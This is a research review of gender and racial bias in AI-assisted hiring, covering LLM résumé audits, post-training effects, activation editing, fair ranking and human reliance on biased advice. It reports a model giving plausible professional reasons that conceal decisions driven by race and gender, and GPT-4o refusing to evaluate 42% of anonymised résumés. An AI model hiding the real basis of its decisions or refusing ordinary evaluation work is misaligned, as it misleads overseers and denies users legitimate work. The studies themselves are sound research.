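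After learning from text, a language model goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves. Developers give it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Post-training may teach a model that associates chief executives with men not to act on that association, or even to favor women.

### Older men and younger women online

The association between men and age does not reflect the US workforce. Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference between the ages of working men and women in census data from 2009 onwards. But women were consistently younger than men in the almost 1.4 million pictures and videos they analysed from sites such as Google, YouTube and Wikipedia.

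For the main set of Google and Wikipedia images, the researchers hired 6,392 people to judge the gender and age of each face. The age gap also appeared in photographs of celebrities with known birth dates, so it did not depend on these judgments. Among the celebrities on the film website IMDb, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on average.

The census gives ages by gender only for five broad industries, so the researchers could not check individual occupations against it. In sales, services and production, working women were older than working men in every year the researchers examined, yet Google's images showed men as older than women in all three. Men were also more likely to look older than women in images of high-status and well-paid occupations, although these correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

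An experiment with 459 US adults tested whether image search affects what people believe. Each participant estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations. Before each estimate, one group searched Google Images for the occupation and uploaded a picture of someone doing the job. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples.

Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. But they chose their own pictures, so this gap partly reflects what they already believed. In the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female already put its average age 2.15 years lower. Searching for images widened that gap by 0.84 years, a better estimate of the search's effect. The control group also preferred older recruits for occupations they associated with men.

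Then, in June 2024, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a model that powered ChatGPT, to write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity and familiarity, and requested 20 résumés for each name in each occupation. They also requested some résumés without supplying a name, which brought the total to nearly 40,000. For the same occupation, the model made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

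GPT-4o mini next scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year raised men's scores more than women's. Young women outscored young men, but older men received the highest scores. A company using this model might therefore favour women for junior posts, while a board using it to choose among candidates in their fifties might favour men.

The differences were small, though large enough to change a close ranking. Each year of age added about 0.04 points more to men's scores than to women's, which comes to 1.2 points over thirty years. The model wrote a separate résumé for each name, so the older men may also have scored well because it invented better careers for them.

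### Tests with identical candidates

Paired tests avoid that problem by changing only the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 models, each on 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates for entry-level jobs at large US companies. Each model read one short profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. It gave the man and the woman the same answer in about 95% of pairs. In the rest, it approved only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827.

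Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by between 0.18 points for Gemma 4 31B and 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. The newest model in the audit dates from April 2026, and the results vary too much between releases for a company to assume that a later model behaves the same way.

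In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two candidates. Each model read a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that differences between the CVs cancelled out.

The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. Every model favoured women overall, and women were chosen more often in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Stating each candidate's gender alongside the name raised the women's share to 58.9%. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternating which label the man received, reduced it to half.

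The preference for women was stronger in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48. The models therefore seemed to combine a general preference for women with traditional stereotypes about who does which job.

A candidate's place in the prompt mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate in 63.5% of decisions, and 21 of the 22 had a significant preference for whoever came first. Together, the two averages imply that the models chose the woman about 70% of the time when she came first but 43% when she came second. A company that always listed men first could therefore end up with mostly men, even with models that favoured women. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this technical bias, like that of a program that breaks ties by the order of the archive.

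In Japan, women hold about 11% of managerial positions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favoured men when the prompt, company and résumé format were all Japanese. They gave 60 résumés to five models under 12 pairs of men's and women's names.

On a 10-point scale, the same résumé scored an average of 0.162 points higher with a woman's name than with a man's. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Women even scored 0.141 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. However, the résumés were Americans' résumés that a language model had converted to the Japanese format, so they did not describe typical Japanese careers.

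### Systems that favour men

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found the opposite preference in systems that search for résumés. They tested three embedding models, which turn whole documents into lists of numbers. These systems rank résumés by how similar their numbers are to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan examined the top 10% of résumés.

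The researchers ran 27 tests, one for each model in each of nine occupations. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the other 37%. The result also depended on race. When the researchers compared Black men's names with Black women's, the men's names had the advantage in only 14.8% of tests.

These systems compare documents without giving an opinion about a candidate. Post-training that teaches a chatbot to give fair answers may therefore do little to change the associations these systems rely on, but Wilson and Caliskan did not test this explanation.

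Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi studied six open models, which anyone can download. They showed each model 332,044 Indian job advertisements, told it that "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" were equally qualified, and asked which of them should get an interview. In the main test, three of the six models chose women more often, and reversing the order of the two names completely changed some of the results. The researchers nevertheless conclude that most of the models favour men.

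| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, order reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 87% | 99% | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| Ministral | 1% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17% | 20% | 18% |

When the results are averaged over both orders, three models favoured women and two favoured men. Qwen's bias towards men is the clearest, because it barely changed with the order. Ministral chose almost entirely by the order in which the candidates were listed, which is why it looks extremely biased against women in the first column.

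### Why the results differ

Gao and colleagues report that language models favoured men in 2023 but that later generations favoured women. The evidence for the earlier preference comes from one model, and other studies disagree about it. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, the JobFair benchmark showed that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries it covered.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) also tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Across all of them, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. The supposed reversal may therefore be due as much to how the tests were designed as to the age of the models.

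The direction of the bias can also change with the question. Gerszberg and colleagues asked the same models what salary to offer, and all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended less for women on average. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap, for one model in consulting, was 11 cents.

A slight preference looks larger when a model has to choose between candidates than when it scores them. When the models Rozado tested scored each CV separately, the difference between men and women was negligible. But if a model scores a woman 7.01 and an equally qualified man 7.00, it picks the woman every time it has to choose between them, even though the scores are almost the same. Real candidates usually differ by more than this, so gender matters most when the finalists are very close.

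The amount of information the models receive also matters. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave them no profiles, so the models had little information besides gender and the type of job. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used real résumés and added details that a recruiter might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture.

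In the simple setting, with instructions not to discriminate, the four open models tested showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. With the realistic details, interview rates for candidates with identical résumés differed by up to 12 points. All the significant gaps favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial gaps.

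Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. A search for a single chief executive is much more selective than that, so a test with easy standards may not show how a model would behave in such a search.

### Does post-training cause the preference for women?

Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. GPT-3.5-turbo also went through post-training, so the cause would have to be a change in how post-training was done.

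*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. It found 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favouring women. Developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models not to disadvantage women. According to the paper, testing this properly would require comparing a model with its version from before post-training.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pairs of models with and without post-training. Post-training raised the advantage of women over identical men from under 3% to about 13%, an increase of 396%. Across all the models in the study, the advantage after post-training was roughly equal to that of an extra year of education. In comparable experiments with human employers, women had an advantage of about 4%.

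The 396% increase in the weight of gender is less dramatic than it sounds, because post-training also raised the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%. Before post-training, the models' choices had almost nothing to do with the candidates' qualifications. Post-training made the models respond to the whole profile, including gender. Still, a fair model would give gender no weight, and post-training raised the weight of gender somewhat more than that of any qualification.

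The models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, and post-training had widened this gap.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through each stage of post-training. They asked it, without specifying the workers' gender, to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. Each stage made the model more likely to write about a woman, and by the last stage the odds of the worker being a woman were 3.14 times what they were before post-training. An increase of that size would raise a share of 50% women to about 76%.

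The stereotypes about particular occupations remained, which fits the pattern in Rozado's results. The researchers also looked for the cause of the shift in the example answers used in the first stage. These contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, so word counts alone don't explain the shift.

### What is known about senior jobs

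Most of these tests concern junior or ordinary professional jobs. Wilson and Caliskan included chief executives among their nine occupations, but their article reports only combined results. Hoffstedde and colleagues included a finance manager, and the preference for women was about as strong for that job as for the job of doctor.

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest evidence, covering 177 occupations. The advantage for women grew with the hourly wage, and the comparison of paired models showed that post-training had introduced this pattern. *BiasLab* (2026) had models judge statements about male and female leaders. The models disagreed with the claim that men make better managers more strongly than they agreed with the claim that women do.

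Other results suggest a preference for men. Even after Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model to choose women for half of the job advertisements, most models chose women for the lower-paid jobs. With Llama 3.1, the jobs for which it chose women paid about 9% less. The model was also more likely to choose a man when an advertisement mentioned supervision, money or power, which descriptions of a chief executive's job often mention.

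These findings can all be true, because the tests varied different things. Wang and colleagues changed the gender on an otherwise identical profile, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi provided no profile, so stereotypes about the job could have more influence. When GPT-4o mini scored résumés, men had an advantage only among older applicants. A real CEO search combines detailed profiles, older candidates and a job strongly associated with men, so these studies are not enough to predict which gender a model would favor. A board could learn more by swapping the names on its own candidates' profiles and asking the model to rank them again.

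### Instructions, names and order

Hoffstedde and colleagues tried the easiest remedy by instructing their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for women fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, which was not statistically significant. In Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for women grew slightly.

Gerszberg and colleagues tried asking the models for a fair and unbiased evaluation, and tried asking them to explain their answers. Neither request consistently reduced bias. Asking for an explanation also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

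A model's explanations don't reliably reveal bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race and gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted a Black woman and rejected a white man with the same résumé, and gave plausible professional reasons for both decisions.

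Removing names worked much better. In the Japanese study, it eliminated 0.135 points of the 0.139-point advantage. This was almost certain to happen because the man's and woman's versions of each résumé were identical without the name. But real résumés contain many other clues to gender, as the earlier studies of anonymised résumés found. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name, so the figures for this remedy exclude it.

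A company can correct for order by running each comparison twice, with the candidates reversed the second time, and treating a changed answer as a tie. For a longer list, it can shuffle the candidates several times and average their ranks. Neutral labels alone don't solve the problem, because the models in Rozado's study chose "Candidate A" slightly more often than "Candidate B".

### Editing the model's internal representations

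Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using gender at all. As a language model reads a text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Their method changes these numbers while the model is working:

1. The researchers give the model many short texts that are alike except for the gender of the person described.
2. They average the activations for men and for women. The difference between the averages gives a direction that represents gender.
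3. They find the midpoint between the two averages along this direction.
4. When the model reads a résumé, they move its activations to that midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

Suppose men average 4 on this scale and women average −2. The midpoint is 1, so résumés at 3.5 and −1.5 both move to 1, and the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish them. The researchers did the same for race.

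The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to below 1 point. It worked on real résumés even though the researchers had found the directions using artificial texts. It also reduced racial bias when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a university's alumni network, which suggests that it can handle some proxies and not only names. The researchers did not run that test for gender.

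The method reduced general ability more in some models than in others. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a company that uses ChatGPT or Claude over the internet cannot apply it.

The edit can also change how many candidates the model accepts. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67% afterwards. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group would add only 6 points to the overall rate, so the edit must have affected more than that gap. A company that used the edit would need to recheck its acceptance standard.

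## How does the display of results add bias?

Companies often turn a model's scores into a ranked list for directors. The list does not show how far apart the scores are, and people look at the top more than the bottom. Directors may therefore pay much more attention to one candidate than to another with nearly the same score.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat attention as a scarce resource that a ranking distributes. They start from position bias, the fraction of viewers who examine whoever is at a given rank. A candidate's exposure is the position bias of her rank. If different viewers see different orders, her exposure is an average over the ranks she might occupy:

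exposure of candidate *i* = Σ (probability that *i* is at rank *j*) × (position bias of rank *j*)

Researchers can measure position bias by tracking viewers' eyes or estimate it with experiments that swap items in the list, according to *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019). They commonly assume that attention falls as 1/log2(1 + rank). Under this assumption, the second candidate gets 63% as much attention as the first, and the tenth gets 29%.

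Suppose a model scores five men 0.300 and five women 0.299. The men take ranks 1 to 5 and the women ranks 6 to 10.

| Order of the list | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By score, so all the men come first | 0.590 | 0.319 | 1.85 |
| Alternating, with a man first | 0.504 | 0.404 | 1.25 |
| Alternating, with a woman first for half the viewers | 0.454 | 0.454 | 1.00 |

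A difference of a third of one percent in score gives the men 85% more attention. If the directors read only the first five profiles, the women get no attention.

Singh and Joachims give a similar example with three men, whose average relevance to employers is 0.79, and three women, whose average is 0.76. They write that the women get 30% less exposure, but their formula gives 45% less. They point out that the men's small lead might exist only because 3% of employers are biased.

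They offer several standards for a fair list. One requires equal average exposure for men and women. Another requires each group's exposure to be proportional to its average relevance, which a company would have to estimate from the model's scores. For the ten candidates above, the two standards require almost the same exposure.

They differ for the slate of ten strong men and ten strong women from the example archive. The model scores each man 0.30 and each woman 0.15, so the proportional standard would allow the men twice the women's exposure. Listing all ten men first gives them only 1.82 times as much, if the directors look through all twenty names. Because the proportional standard treats the scores as correct, a list that puts every man above every equally able woman would meet it.

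### Shortlists and score bands

A company can give its directors an unordered shortlist instead. This removes the ranks, but the candidate who just misses the shortlist still gets no attention. The names also have to appear in some order on the page, and alphabetical order would favour Adams over Young. Showing each director a different random order gives every shortlisted candidate the same expected exposure. Singh and Joachims suggest that a viewer who repeats a search should see the same order each time.

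Score bands keep some of the model's information. The company groups candidates whose scores are too close to distinguish reliably and shuffles the names within each group. The 0.300 and 0.299 in the example clearly belong together, because even with simple counts of past appointments, telling a rate of 30.0% from one of 29.9% would take records of roughly 1.6 million executives of each sex.

The edges of the bands can recreate the problem. If one band ended at 0.2995, all five men would fall above it and all five women below. Bands also do little about a large bias in the scores. A band wide enough to hold both the strong men and the strong women from the slate would also include, or nearly include, weak men, who score 0.10.

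### Résumé search engines

Recruiters already depend on ranked lists when they search for candidates on job sites. *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018) covers search results for about 855,000 candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, collected for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. Controlled experiments showed that the sites did not use a candidate's inferred gender as an explicit feature.

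Men nevertheless ranked slightly higher than women with the same recorded features. The study's supplement, *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, reports 12 versions of the analysis. Men ranked higher in all 12, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. A man with the same features as a woman ranked 50th would have ranked between about 48th and 50th.

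The unadjusted gap was sometimes much larger. Among CareerBuilder's top 1,000 results, men had an average rank of 210 and women 248. Among candidates matched by search, education, experience and other features, men averaged 290 and women 291. Most of the gap therefore came from differences in the searches and the candidates' records. Some of the matched features may be proxies for gender, so matching on them could hide some bias.

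How much these differences matter depends on how quickly recruiters stop reading. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) reanalysed 692 of the result lists under many assumptions about attention. 6% of the lists appeared biased against women and 3% against men whichever assumption was used. Most lists appeared fair under at least one assumption, but under each assumption women were under-represented more often than men.

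### Image searches for "CEO"

Search results can also influence what people believe about who does a job. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) examined the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations in July 2013. Women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO", but 27% of chief executives in US labour statistics for 2012, according to the University of Washington.

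How well the images represent women depends on the comparison. The labour statistics cover chief executives in general, including those of small organisations. The images over-represented women compared with the Fortune 500, where women held only 5% of CEO posts in 2018.

"CEO" was also one of the more extreme cases. For nearly half the occupations, the share of women in the images was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce. On average, women would have made up about 45% of the results for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women.

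Kay and colleagues then tested whether the images changed people's beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they looked at search results with an altered gender balance and estimated again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. For example, someone who had said 30% and then saw results with 80% women would answer about 33% or 34%. The study measured only this immediate effect.

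Correcting the images may make users less satisfied with them. When participants chose a picture to illustrate an occupation, they tended to pick someone of its majority gender, even after the researchers accounted for how professional each person looked. A search engine that learned from such choices might keep showing stereotypical images.

Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, according to Devitt's *Search engines have a gender bias problem*. The results showed a higher proportion of men in countries with greater gender inequality. They found the same pattern when they repeated the search three months later for 52 countries. This correlation does not establish that inequality caused the difference in the images.

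The pair also ran experiments with nearly 400 Americans, using four unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker (a wig maker). Participants at first thought a man was more likely to do each job. Some then saw images of about 90% men, as in the results for Hungary and Turkey, and still thought so. Others saw equal numbers of men and women, as in Iceland and Finland, and came to think a woman was more likely. They were also more likely to choose the woman when hiring one of two candidates from photographs. Most people already have a firm idea of what a chief executive looks like, so images of CEOs would probably have a weaker effect.

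People can now generate such pictures instead of searching for them. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) produced 8,000 images of workers in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images, and in 57.6% of those of historically female occupations. Women's share of the images averaged 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the workforce.

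Newer versions were not consistently less biased. SDXL, one of the most widely used, had a stronger gender skew than both the older SD 1.5 and the newer SD 3 Medium. A preliminary comparison on five occupations suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of them.

### Job advertisements and the price of attention

Display can disadvantage women even when no part of the system has learned from biased decisions. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) studied an online advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser wanted it to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it.

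The cause was the price of advertising. The Lazaridis Institute explains that many advertisers want to reach young women, especially those aged 25 to 34, so showing them an advertisement costs more. An algorithm that seeks the most views for the money will therefore show the advertisement to more men.

Suppose a company spends $600 advertising a training programme for future executives. If a view costs 5 cents for a man and 6 cents for a woman, the money buys 12,000 views by men or 10,000 by women. An algorithm that maximises views will buy only men's views as long as enough are available. This bias doesn't come from the records of past executives, so correcting them would not help. The company could set aside part of the budget for reaching women, but the law may restrict targeting job advertisements by gender.

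MIT Technology Review (2021) reports that LinkedIn found bias in its matching algorithms, which ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. Men often pursue new opportunities more aggressively than women, so the algorithms referred more men for open positions. LinkedIn built another system to counteract this.

### Re-ranking to match the qualified pool

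Re-ranking changes the order of the candidates after the model has scored them. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method LinkedIn adopted for Recruiter, its product for companies searching for candidates. The method is meant to give the top of the list, however far down a recruiter reads, about the same gender balance as the pool of qualified people.

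1. The system finds all the candidates who meet the recruiter's search criteria. The shares of men and women among them become the targets.
2. The model scores these candidates, and the system sorts the men and the women into separate lists by score.
3. For each rank, the system multiplies the rank by each target share. Rounding the result down gives the minimum number of men or women who must have appeared by that point, and rounding up gives the maximum.
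4. If either group is below its minimum, the system places that group's best remaining candidate next.
5. Otherwise, it compares the best remaining man and woman, leaving out any group that has reached its maximum, and places whoever has the higher score.

The five men score 0.300, the five women score 0.299, and each group has a target of 50%. At rank 1, neither group has a minimum yet, so the system places a man because his score is higher. By rank 2, the list must include one woman, so the system places a woman next. Repeating these steps produces the alternating list with a man first. The men still get 25% more exposure than the women, although the list meets its targets at every rank.

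The method helps women less when the pool contains few of them. Ranking the whole example archive by score puts the first woman at rank 401. Women are 20% of the archive, so re-ranking moves the first woman up to rank 5 and the second to rank 10. A board that interviews only the top three will still meet no women.

Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking partly because it works with any model and without changes to the training data. It can also follow other adjustments to the list, such as removing people who work at the recruiter's own company. They see it as a fail-safe that can accompany efforts to reduce bias in the data or the model.

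Their method, DetGreedy, always meets its minimums for two or three groups. With four or more, such as combinations of gender and age, it sometimes fails because the minimums for several groups can increase at the same rank. The researchers also designed a slower alternative that looks ahead and can revise earlier placements, and proved that it always meets the minimums.

### LinkedIn's live test

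LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A randomly chosen half saw the re-ranked results, and the other half saw the original order.

| Measure | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for both genders at every rank | 33% | 95% |
| Average representation of the more disadvantaged gender in the top 100, relative to its target | about 77% | about 99% |

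The number of messages recruiters sent to candidates did not change significantly, and neither did the number that received a positive reply. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all Recruiter users worldwide.

The test is strong evidence that re-ranking can change a list without making recruiters less active. But messages are an early step in hiring, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a more balanced list led companies to hire more women.

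*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025), an outside audit, found that the top of LinkedIn's lists was still unbalanced several years later. It covered rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches in New York. In searches for specific positions, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of all the results in nearly every case. The gap had mostly disappeared by about rank 75 to 100.

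Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since a list of three people, for example, cannot be exactly half women. The researchers therefore subtracted the smallest possible imbalance at each rank, but women were still under-represented at the top.

Women's rankings were also less stable. In searches repeated over five days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about 7 percentage points more often than men. It is unclear from the audit whether candidates left because they had found a job or because the algorithm had moved them.

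Behzad and colleagues infer from the shrinking gap that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by gender. This is weak evidence, because the share of women counted from the top of any complete list must approach their share of the pool near the end, and many of these lists had only a few hundred names. LinkedIn may also have changed its method since 2019. The audit used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that shows only people within three steps of the user's network, so its results may not hold for the full product.

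### Merit, targets and gender data

Re-ranking places some candidates above others with higher scores, which critics can call unfair to the people who move down. The strength of this objection depends on what the scores measure. In the slate of twenty, everyone is equally able and the men score higher only because the boards preferred men, so alternating men and women never places a less able candidate above a more able one.

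Equal exposure also makes the list only slightly less useful to employers when the scores measure ability accurately but are very close. In an example from Singh and Joachims with six similar candidates, giving men and women equal exposure reduced the list's usefulness by only 0.4%. But their equal-exposure rule ignores relevance, so it would produce the same order if the men's relevance were about 0.81 and the women's about 0.02, and the list would then lose about a fifth of its usefulness. LinkedIn limits this risk by counting only people who meet the search criteria, although they may not be equally qualified.

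Those criteria also determine the target. A search of the example archive for strong executives finds 400 men and 100 women, so the target is 20% women. If the recruiter adds a requirement for an unbroken career, 320 men and 40 women remain, and the target falls to 11%. The list then has to include its first woman by rank 9 instead of rank 5. The re-ranked list would still count as representative, even though career breaks are unrelated to ability in the archive.

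A company could choose a different target, such as women's share of all its managers, a legal quota or a voluntary commitment. Geyik and colleagues say that ethical, social and legal considerations should guide this choice, because the algorithm will accept any target.

The maximum can also hold women back. With a target of 20%, the top ten can include no more than two women, even if the ten highest scorers are all women. A company that only wants to guarantee women a minimum could drop the maximum for them, but it would then treat men and women differently.

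Re-ranking also requires knowing every candidate's gender, which a company may not. Behzad and colleagues inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels agreed with manual checks of names and photographs in 95% of cases. Even a few errors matter when a list has places for only two women, because a mislabelled man could take one of them. Their method also recognised only two genders. Race was much harder to infer, and even with just two categories, white and other, the automatic labels agreed with the manual ones only 72% of the time.

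LinkedIn has also described a milder measure that does not change the order of candidates. It notifies recruiters when a group is under-represented in their search results and suggests changes to the filters. Behzad and colleagues did not see this notice in any of their searches.

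## What happens when people act on the ranking?

A ranking affects candidates only when someone uses it. Directors may use it to find extra candidates or to reject people, and they may follow it closely or ignore it. Their decisions can also become training data for the next model.

### Suggesting candidates and rejecting them

Suppose directors have a longlist of five strong men and five strong women. They ask the model from the example archive for ten more names, and it returns ten strong men. Women's share of the longlist falls from a half to a quarter, but all five women remain candidates. If the directors instead use the same scores to cut the original longlist to five, they reject every woman.

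*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares such uses at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for people to contact about a vacancy. A model gives them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip before searching the database themselves. The data cover 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
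|---|---|
| Model alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own later searches | 0.88 |

Used alone, the model would have disadvantaged women more than the recruiters did. The most balanced results came when recruiters used its list as a starting point for their own search. It is unclear why, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. Recruiters also decided when to check the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the jobs where they checked it may differ from the jobs where they didn't.

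The ratios are based on everyone in the database, not just the people qualified for each job, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower them even if recruiters had no bias. Men account for about three quarters of the CVs in the category for executives and board members, but recruiters contacted women in that category at 1.39 times the rate for men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been compensating for the shortage of women.

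A model's effect can also change when a company uses it in another country. In the example archive, the model that uses career breaks instead of gender gives strong men an average score of 0.274 and strong women 0.255. Suppose a company uses this model in a country where military service has interrupted the careers of 90% of men, but women's careers are the same as before. The average for strong men falls to 0.240, so the model now favours women.

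Moving a model between jobs carries a similar risk, because a feature that predicts success in one job may not matter in the other. Reusing a model also spreads its errors to more jobs. Bommasani and colleagues simulated 939 applicants applying to every position covered by 495 pymetrics models. No applicant was rejected by all 495, but applicants had to be assessed by 25 models before the share rejected by every one fell below 0.1%. The researchers note that applicants might need more than 25 applications in practice, because several positions may share a model.

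### Do people correct biased advice?

Companies often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable résumé-screening scenarios for 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well-paid and high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-paid and low-status, such as housekeeper.

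In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with résumés of similar quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which a participant chose him. Every remaining selection therefore included either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

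Participants first chose without advice, then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on tests of real language models, which recommended white candidates about three quarters of the time. The researchers also reversed this bias to favour non-white candidates. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

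| Recommendations | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly from moderately biased recommendations. They resisted severely biased ones a little, but still followed them in most scenarios.

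Distrusting the advice only partly protected people from its bias. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to choose a majority of white candidates when the advice severely favoured non-white candidates. Among people who called the advice unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may notice familiar bias more easily.

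Some participants took an implicit-association test before screening the résumés, while others took it afterwards. The test uses how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure which groups they associate with high or low status. Taking it first appeared to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but this is weak evidence that such tests would reduce bias. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant. Participants' test scores also did not help predict their choices.

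The four qualified candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore does not show how often people would follow advice to choose a weak candidate over a strong one. But a biased ranking does the same kind of harm when the finalists for CEO are equally able.

### Does the same happen with gender?

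Wilson and colleagues tested only racial bias, and all their candidates were men. Participants followed the advice whichever racial group it favoured, which suggests that they were responding to the recommendation itself and not only to a stereotype. People might therefore also follow advice that favours men, but the percentages may differ.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) studied gender directly in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. Participants saw eight biographies and picked the four that belonged to a given occupation. In the surgeon task, people working alone recognised male surgeons 6 percentage points more often than female ones, not a significant difference. The gap rose to 16 points when participants saw recommendations from a simple word-based model, which had the same gap. A neural network had a gap of 7 points, but people who used it had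 a gap of only 3.

The word-based model may not have caused the whole gap, because participants also had a gap of 13 points when they received random recommendations for the same task. The evidence is clearer that they trusted the word-based model too much. They accepted 81% of its wrong recommendations about surgeons, compared with 56% of the random ones.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found that professionals relied on advice much less. Its 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants had done well in a task such as adding up numbers.

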